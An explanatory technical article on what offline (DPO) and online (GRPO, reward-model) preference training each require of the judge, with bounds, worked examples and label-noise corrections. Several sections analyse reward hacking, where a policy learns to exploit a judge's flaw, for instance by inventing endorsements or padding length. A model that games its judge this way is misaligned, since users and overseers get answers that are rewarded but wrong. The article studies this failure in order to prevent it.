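# What Offline and Online Preference Training Each Require of the Judge

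## How a judge's verdicts reach the model in offline and online training

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and has usually learned to respond to instructions through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers. Preference training uses a judge's verdicts to teach the model which of two passable answers people would prefer, which neither earlier step does.

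Developers use three main kinds of judge. A human rater reads two answers and picks one. A reward model, which is a second neural network, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates the answer's quality. It is usually trained on earlier verdicts from human raters. An ordinary language model can also judge when prompted to compare or grade answers, sometimes against a written checklist. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, and that of one from a frontier model at less than a cent.

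Researchers call the model under training the policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Training uses it to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

In offline training, the judge labels a fixed set of answers before training begins, and the policy then learns from those stored labels. In online training, the judge scores new answers from the current policy throughout training.

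One prompt can illustrate both offline and online training. Someone asks, "Why does the Moon have phases?" According to answer A, the Sun lights half of the Moon, and an observer on Earth sees more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits. According to answer B, the phases are caused by the Earth's shadow, a common mistake, since that shadow causes lunar eclipses.

### What a verdict means

Training needs a way to turn "A beat B" into a quantity. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$ and that the better answer wins more often the further ahead it is:

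$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, it wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, it wins 88 per cent. Under this model, even a sound judge's verdicts will sometimes disagree with each other.

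Given such scores, the standard aim of preference training is to earn high ones without wandering far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ means an average) over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the policy itself writes. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also averaged over the prompts. It measures drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the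 strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model, acting as the judge, is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

### Offline training: two answers and one recorded verdict

When a rater compares answers A and B and chooses A, the dataset gains one triple, made up of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on such triples without a separate reward model.

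It works because the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a given score $r$ is the reference policy, reweighted in favour of high-scoring answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write $g_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which the policy has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. If the policy is the best one, solving the equation for the score gives $\beta \log g_\theta(y)$ plus a constant, $\beta \log Z(x)$. So a policy implies a score for every answer, namely how much more probable it has made that answer than the reference policy did. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and the awkward $Z(x)$, identical for both answers, drops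 out. What remains is the DPO loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log g_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser of the recorded comparison, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is now over the labelled triples in the dataset.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$. Before the first update the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the Moon pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls only to about 0.63. For the policy to imply that A wins 73 per cent of the time, the odds of A against B have to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Small changes per token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this growth, because the probability of an answer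 is a product over all its tokens. If each answer has fifty tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in A by about 10 per cent and lower that of each token in B by about 10 per cent.

The size of each update depends on how far the policy already agrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update raises the likelihood of the winner $y_w$ and lowers that of the loser $y_l$ with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the score that the policy implies. The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label. This is sensible if the label is right. But if the rater clicked on B by accident, the bad label has the most effect on a policy that had the Moon's phases correct.

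Nobody consults the judge again after its verdict is recorded. The loss constrains only the gap between A and B, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, B's by more. The lost probability must go to other answers, which no judge has ruled on, so the result depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents what the trained policy may write.

### Online training: new answers, new scores, and round again

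Online training usually begins with recorded verdicts too. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage procedure in which developers first fit a reward model to a fixed set of human preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then use it to score whatever the policy produces. The human verdicts reach the policy indirectly, through the reward model, which has to generalize from them to answers no rater saw.

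A popular algorithm for the second stage is group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the judge gives each a score $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

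The advantage $A_i$ of answer $i$ says how far it stands above or below its own group, measured in standard deviations (std, the typical spread of the scores). Four new answers to the Moon question might come out like this:

| New answer | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lit half seen from changing angles, clearly put | 8 | +1.41 |
| The same explanation, clumsily put | 6 | 0 |
| The same explanation with a digression on tides | 6 | 0 |
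| The Earth's shadow | 4 | −1.41 |

The update then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers that of every token in the last. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability, and the loss also includes the KL penalty. The updated policy then writes four more answers, and the judge scores them. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, a $\beta$ of 0.04 and one update per round of sampling. Some later recipes constrain the policy less. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits the KL penalty, which removes the explicit pull back towards the reference policy.

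Under this formula, a judge's mistakes matter only if they change the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt. A judge that scores every answer in the group three points too high does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the error. The same holds offline. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two scoring functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt yield the same preferences and the same best policy.

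Dividing by the standard deviation also means that when a group's scores are nearly equal, a slight, arbitrary difference can affect the model as much as a well-founded preference. Scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9, for example, produce exactly the advantages in the table. When all the scores are identical, the model has nothing to learn from them, and implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

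People rarely judge answers live during training because there are so many to score. The *DeepSeekMath* training set held about 144,000 questions, so one pass through it with 64 answers per question requires about 9.2 million scores. These would cost over $9 million at a dollar each, or about $92,000 at a cent each.

### Semi-online training, and DPO on fresh answers

Semi-online training falls between the two. It proceeds in rounds of sampling answers, labeling them and training for a while, with each new round sampling from the improved policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of updates, $s$, between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Online training is $s = 1$, offline training is $s = \infty$, and the paper also tries values of 5, 10 and 100.

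They ran the DPO loss at every setting from offline to online. This is possible because DPO is only a loss, and nothing in its formula requires the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ to be old. "Offline" describes when the labels are made. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already used DPO online. At each step, the current policy writes two answers, a prompted language model picks one, and the policy is trained on that pair with the DPO loss. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the choice of loss as separate from the choice between offline and online answers.

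The timing itself also affects results. On mathematics problems, where a program that checks the final answer can serve as judge, Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that solved 47.4 per cent of the Math500 benchmark. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7 per cent, DPO with $s = 100$ to 58.9, fully online DPO to 58.7 and GRPO to 58.1. With standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, the last three results are indistinguishable, but the gap between them and offline DPO is real. All the DPO runs used the same starting model, loss and checking program, so the gap most likely comes from training on fresher answers.

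Papers use "online" and "offline" differently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves "online" for settings where developers can collect additional preference data as they go. A run with a frozen reward model is therefore offline by that definition, even though the policy keeps generating new answers. It is online under the definition used here because the judge keeps scoring those answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the online/offline distinction from whether the answers came from the current policy ("on-policy") or another source ("off-policy").

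### Three kinds of judge error

When a tired rater means to choose answer A but clicks on B, the label error is random because it doesn't depend on what the answers say. Errors like this weaken the preference signal but don't reverse it. If careful raters would pick A 90 per cent of the time and a fifth of all clicks are accidental reversals, A still wins 74 per cent of the recorded verdicts, and more data will make that majority clearer.

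Systematic bias is a consistent preference for a feature that does not make an answer better. A judge that favours length will pick a rambling account of the Moon over a concise one and repeat the mistake on other prompts, so more data only reinforces it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from language models have low noise and high bias.

A false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepts as good, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers of a given kind that the judge accepts. For example, on a multiple-choice mathematics question with five options, a checker that looks only at the final letter will accept one in five blind guesses, even though a guess contains no reasoning worth rewarding. Lanchantin and colleagues removed such questions from their training data for this reason.

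In online training, a false positive can lead to more false positives. If the shadow answer in the table adds the invented endorsement "as NASA has confirmed" and the judge raises its score from 4 to 8 as a result, the scores become 8, 6, 6 and 8, and the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. The policy learns to invent more endorsements and to avoid two correct explanations. The next group will probably contain more endorsements for the judge to reward. In offline training, the same weakness does damage only if the fixed dataset contains answers with invented endorsements, and no new samples are generated that could compound the damage.

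This contrast leads to the usual rule that offline training needs unbiased labels and online training needs a judge that resists exploitation. Offline training learns from a fixed file, so it can average out random errors but not a consistent bias. In online training, the policy keeps producing new answers and repeats whatever scores well. The division may be too neat, because a policy can also exploit bias. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on open-ended requests with an off-the-shelf reward model, the answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, which they attribute to the reward model's bias toward longer answers. The rule to be tested is therefore that unbiased labels matter most for offline training and resistance to exploitation matters most for online training.

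## Which answers the judge must get right

A judge's mistakes affect training only if they fall on answers the judge has to label. In offline training, those are the answers in the dataset, so a judge that ranks them correctly produces no wrong labels, however badly it ranks other answers. In online training, the judge has to be right on every answer the policy can reach, including some that the reference policy almost never gives.

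How far the policy can move from the reference model depends on the judge's scores and on $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. We first introduce an identity, then use it in a small worked example to show how.

### From error on the data to error under the trained policy

Let $e(x, y)$ be the judge's score for an answer minus the answer's true quality. Developers can estimate the average of $e$ on answers they have checked, which in the simplest case come from the reference policy. What they want to know is its average on the answers of the trained policy $\pi$. The two averages are related by

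$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; e(x,y)\right]$$

If training makes an answer sixty times as common, the judge's error on that answer counts sixty times as much, and errors on answers the policy no longer gives stop counting. Training raises the probability of answers with high scores, and some scores are high because the judge is wrong. The judge can therefore be less accurate on average after training than before, whereas its average accuracy would stay the same if the changes in frequency were unrelated to its errors.

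Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn the identity into a bound:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]} \;\times\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

The first factor is a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 while the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that are rare in the data. The second is the judge's root-mean-square error on the data. Tang and colleagues add a separate factor for shifts in the prompts. If coding questions make up 5 per cent of the prompts in the judge's training data but half of the prompts the policy receives, that factor is about 2.3 even before the policy changes.

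### A flaw in one answer out of a hundred

Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers contain an invented endorsement, like the one from NASA in the Moon example. The judge scores these answers 1, although their true quality is 0. It correctly scores all other answers 0.5. This judge looks very good on the reference policy's answers, because it scores 99 per cent of them correctly and its average score of 0.505 is only 0.01 above the true average of 0.495.

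The best policy for the KL-penalized objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose flawed answers have a total reference probability of 1 per cent and a reward of 1, while all other answers have a reward of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the flawed answers have a total weight of $0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220$ and the others $0.99 \times e^{5} \approx 147$, so the flawed share rises to about 60 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.027 and 1.63, and the flawed share rises only to about 1.6 per cent.

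| Policy | Flawed answers | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Trained, $\beta = 1$ | 1.6% | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.05$ | 99.6% | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Every row uses the same judge, whose root-mean-square error on the reference answers is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the coverage coefficient is 6.0, so the gap between judged and true quality can be at most 0.60, which is also the actual gap. The gap reaches the bound because all the judge's error is on the answers whose probability rose most. Bounds of this sort are usually much larger than the actual gap. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0.10 and the actual gap is 0.016.

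The KL penalty applied throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 2.1, giving a penalty of 0.21, but its judged score has risen by 0.295, so the objective still increases. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that when all the verdicts come from a fixed dataset, the KL penalty is too weak to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned scores, whether it learns through a reward model or directly through DPO. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from 1, which grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. If half of that divergence replaces the KL divergence in the example, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the flawed share ends at 6 per cent.

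Rarity gives less protection than one might hope. If a share $p$ of reference answers has the flaw, and the judge scores them higher than the rest by a lead of $\Delta$, training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The flaw fills half of the policy's output when

$$\Delta = \beta \,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With a lead of 0.5, a 1 per cent flaw reaches half of all answers at $\beta \approx 0.109$, and a one-in-a-million flaw does so at $\beta \approx 0.036$. The second flaw is ten thousand times rarer, but a penalty about a third as strong is enough to offset that. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. At the bottom of that range, a one-in-a-million flaw needs a lead of only 0.14 to reach half of all answers.

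An answer is "within reach" if the judge gives it a large enough lead, relative to $\beta$, to offset its rarity. The judge's errors on such answers form the judge's exploitation surface. A flaw's exposure is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge rewards it. Exposure grows during training because the policy produces the flaw more often.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. A real run may stop long before it, and the model has to produce a flawed answer at least once before training can reinforce it. GRPO also divides scores by their spread within each group, so its effective $\beta$ differs from the nominal one. Still, the same pattern appears beyond this toy example. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training against a verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either zero or one. Any KL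 penalty keeps the share between the two, but it can get arbitrarily close to one as $\beta$ shrinks.

Training in rounds can weaken the penalty even when $\beta$ stays fixed, because some methods measure drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. Kim and colleagues point out that the exponents then add up, so that after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(K r/\beta)$. Ten rounds at the apparently safe $\beta = 1$ therefore produce the same policy as a single run at $\beta = 0.1$, with 60 per cent of answers flawed.

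### The same judge, used offline

This result does not depend on fresh sampling, because ideal offline training produces it too. Suppose the same judge labels pairs of reference answers, choosing each winner with the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives for its scores. A flawed answer with a score of 1 then beats a sound one with a score of 0.5 in $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62 per cent, of comparisons. DPO fits a policy whose implied scores reproduce that rate, so $\beta \log g_\theta$ must be 0.5 higher for flawed answers than for sound ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of a flawed answer grow by a factor of $e^5$, as before, and the flawed share is again 60 per cent.

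Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that any set of scores matches some policy's implied scores, apart from a constant for each prompt. With enough verdicts on every possible answer, DPO therefore reaches the best policy for the KL-penalized objective under the judge that supplied the labels, whether that judge is good or bad.

The flaw also does not have to be common in the dataset. Of 60,000 random pairs, only about 1,190 would pair a flawed answer with a sound one, and the judge would prefer the flawed answer in about 740 of them. That 2 per cent of the data is enough to estimate the judge's lead at 0.5, give or take 0.06, provided that the model treats invented endorsements as one feature across prompts.

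A fixed dataset protects the policy only against flaws that are absent from it, as rare ones often are. Those 60,000 pairs hold 120,000 answers, so a one-in-a-million flaw has about an 11 per cent chance of appearing at least once. An online run of 9.2 million samples, enough for one pass over the *DeepSeekMath* questions, would meet the flaw about nine times even if training never changed the policy. Ideal training at that paper's $\beta$ of 0.04, with a lead of 0.5, would raise the flaw's share to 21 per cent of answers.

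"Absent" has to cover similar flaws too, because a neural network applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones. Song and colleagues show this in a simulation with 100 possible answers that share 16 features. DPO trained on 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 answers still raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among them. In a second simulation, with 500 answers that had nothing in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half even though the comparisons contained no information about their quality. The verdicts in the first simulation were sound, but a judge's bias toward confident phrasing would presumably spread to similar answers in the same way.

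### Where real offline training departs from the ideal

The equivalence requires many verdicts per pair, but a typical dataset has only one. If A wins that single comparison, its observed win rate is 100 per cent, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B widens without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, for such data, $\beta$ no longer restrains the policies that minimize the loss. These policies put essentially all their probability on answers that never lost a recorded comparison, which can include answers that appear nowhere in the dataset.

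The problem remains even if training stops earlier or aims at a finite gap. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both answers can shrink to zero while the loss stays at its optimum, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that their combined probability declined steadily during a DPO run. Some of the unjudged answers that gain probability as a result may be excellent, but the loss doesn't measure their quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that if the best answers are missing from the comparisons, nothing in the DPO objective explicitly pushes their probability up.

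In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain why the KL penalty from which DPO was derived doesn't prevent the drift. They expand the loss around the starting point and find a squared term that acts as the penalty. Its gradient matches that of the true KL penalty when the answers come from the current policy, but with answers from the reference policy it matches only near the starting point. In a toy problem with four answers, they compared the directions of the two gradients at values of $\beta$ from 1 down to 0.05. The gradients agreed closely in direction when $\beta$ was large but could point in opposing directions when it was small.

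The two routes can also give different results because the models are imperfect. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that two-stage training with a reward model, ordinary DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the truth. It also constructs a case where the true reward is sparse and a reward model needs far fewer verdicts than DPO.

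*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests several explanations for why two-stage training has an advantage over offline training. The advantage is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information from the verdicts that trained it, and sampling new answers adds none. The best-supported explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the data, and online training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. If this is right, the advantage depends on the rule staying accurate for whatever answers the search produces.

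### Song and colleagues' separation theorem

Song and colleagues asked how well a dataset must cover the possible answers before each kind of training can guarantee a good policy. Their counterexample for DPO has three answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and both the reference policy and the best policy give only the first two. Suppose the trained policy's implied scores for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by 0.01, which is still an excellent fit to the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error makes both probabilities $e^{-0.1}$ times what they should be, and the missing 9.5 per cent has to go to $y_3$. No verdict in the data covers $y_3$, so it could be a very bad answer. Since the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

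What rules this out is global coverage. It requires that no policy whatever can make any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as probable as the reference does. Local coverage asks for less: a limit $C_{\text{loc}}$ on the same ratio, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Let $J(\pi)$ be the KL-penalized objective computed with true quality, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it, and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned scores on the data. Then

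$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{offline}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. Each left-hand side is the regret, the amount by which training falls short of the best policy. $C_{\text{loc}}$ can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be far smaller, so the guarantee for online training is never the worse of the two.

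The online result assumes that the judge's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. This limits the trained policy's KL divergence to at most $2R'/\beta$, which keeps the policy inside the region where local coverage applies. Song and colleagues concede that without a limit on the scores, their counterexample would make online training fail too, since a reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score. They consider the assumption reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no comparable limit, because its implied score is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which nothing clips for answers outside the dataset.

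They also tested the diagnosis with a hybrid method that keeps the DPO loss on recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled answers from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 and the win rate, as evaluated by GPT-4, rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent. With 2.8 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. The method used no new verdicts, so at least part of offline training's disadvantage comes from unchecked drift, not from a shortage of labels.

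### Why offline training needs more of the data and online training more of the judge

These theorems favour online training, yet developers commonly regard it as easier to exploit. The two views concern different failures. An offline policy can drift towards answers that nobody has judged, and only a dataset with very wide coverage rules that out. An online policy is less likely to do so, because each new answer is scored and drift is penalised during training. But online training also moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. When Song and colleagues call online methods less prone to reward hacking, they mean the kind that comes from a dataset with poor coverage. The flawed judge in the 1 per cent example is a different case, because the data covered the flaw and the judge still got it wrong.

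Kim and colleagues study DPO in rounds, with new answers from the current policy each time. Both offline and online learners need roughly $C$ verdicts before they can learn much, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. After that, an online learner's own answers become more informative as its policy improves. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\delta$, an offline learner needs on the order of $C/\delta^2$ verdicts, while an online learner needs about $C \ln(R/\delta)$ or $R^2/\delta^2$, whichever is larger, where $R$ bounds how far the best policy lies from the start. For $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the offline learner needs a million verdicts and the online learner about 46,000. But the proof assumes a judge whose verdicts follow the true preferences exactly. Otherwise, they remark, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. If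 the judge is biased, the online learner therefore acquires that bias from fewer verdicts.

Whether online feedback can repair a judge depends on where the new labels come from. Huang and colleagues say online methods reduce over-optimization when people or AI judges label the new answers and those labels improve the reward model. A frozen reward model gets no such correction, even as the answers it scores move further from its training data.

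### What the bounds assume, and how large their constants are

The coverage constants are too large for any of these bounds to certify an actual training run. If a policy always gave one particular fifty-token answer, and each token had a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, the ratio would be $10^{150}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large. Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but its constant can still be enormous. With scores between 0 and 1, the closed-form solution allows a ratio of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The DPO runs in the summarization experiment had an average log-ratio of 45 or more, so the ratio exceeded $10^{19}$ for at least one answer.

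In the 1 per cent example, the largest ratio is only 60 and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, so their product is 6. Quality runs only from 0 to 1, so the online guarantee holds but still allows the collapse from 0.495 to 0.20.

When a judge generalizes well, the danger is smaller than worst-case ratios imply. Kim and colleagues define coverage by features instead of whole answers, so a dataset covers a new answer if it varies enough in the qualities that make that answer good or bad. The resulting coverage coefficient can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio, but in the worst case it also grows exponentially with $R$.

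A more encouraging line of theory requires the data to cover only one good policy. In the 1 per cent example at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under true quality almost never gives a flawed answer, and its average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about 1.01, so the data covers it almost perfectly. The policy that the flawed judge produces has an average ratio of 36. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that both DPO and two-stage training lack this kind of guarantee because they treat estimated scores as exact. Both methods prefer an answer with a slightly higher estimated score, even if that estimate rests on much less evidence. The paper's alternative trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and favours answers on which the policies agree. This guards against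 errors due to scarce data, but it would do little about a judge that consistently rewards invented endorsements, because every part of the dataset would contain the same preference.

Most of these analyses also assume that the labelled answers came from the reference policy, but often they didn't. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose answers come from a pool of language models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on it can't compute how probable those answers were under the models that wrote them, so they can't calculate the ratio that every bound here depends on.

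## Checking the labels of a fixed dataset

An offline run doesn't consult the judge again, so developers have to find bad labels before training starts. Given enough comparisons, DPO reproduces the average verdict on each kind of pair, so wrong labels do harm to the extent that they shift that average. Random errors only pull it towards one half, but a systematic bias can push it past one half and reverse the preference.

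### What accidental flips do to a preference

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and each recorded verdict has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the reverse of what the rater meant. In the dataset, A then wins with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, a preference of 0.70 for A becomes 0.62. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the preference's distance from 0.5 by $1-2\varepsilon$, so A remains preferred at any flip rate below one half.

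Score gaps shrink less evenly. When 20 per cent of labels are flipped, a preference of 0.70 becomes 0.62, and the gap under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A near-certain preference of 0.99 becomes 0.79, and its gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, no recorded gap can exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 in this case. The policy therefore still learns from noisy labels which of two answers is better, but a slightly worse answer becomes harder to distinguish from a much worse one.

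A smaller lead also takes more comparisons to detect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels.

| Flip rate | A preference of 0.70 becomes | Largest recorded score gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 2.20 | 1.6 times as many |
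| 20% | 0.62 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 25 times |

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on one recorded pair, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. The corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO or rDPO, is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

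The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the reversed-label terms and leaves the loss on the true label with a coefficient of $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which equals 1. So the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones.

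The correction matters most when the policy already ranks an easy pair correctly and with confidence. Under plain DPO, correct labels then have a weight close to 0 in the update and flipped labels a weight close to 1. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the net update lowers the policy's confidence until it gives the better answer only an 80 per cent chance of winning. The corrected loss adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here one third, to the weight of every pair. The total weight is then $0.8 \times 0.33$ for correct labels and $0.2 \times 1.33$ for flipped ones. Both products are 0.27, so the updates cancel and the policy stays where it is.

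The formula requires the flip rate, which developers rarely know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. In their test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs, 40 per cent of which had reversed labels. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews from plain DPO an average score of 0.88 out of 1 and those from rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

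rDPO recovered less of the loss in a harder test. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 general-purpose comparisons and measured its win rate against the same model trained with unflipped labels, so 50 per cent means no loss. With 10, 20 and 30 per cent of labels flipped, plain DPO won 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5 per cent of the time. rDPO reached only 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0 per cent, even when given the true flip rate. Part of the shortfall is probably because flips make the data less informative, since at 30 per cent flips the 19,852 comparisons are worth about 3,200 clean ones.

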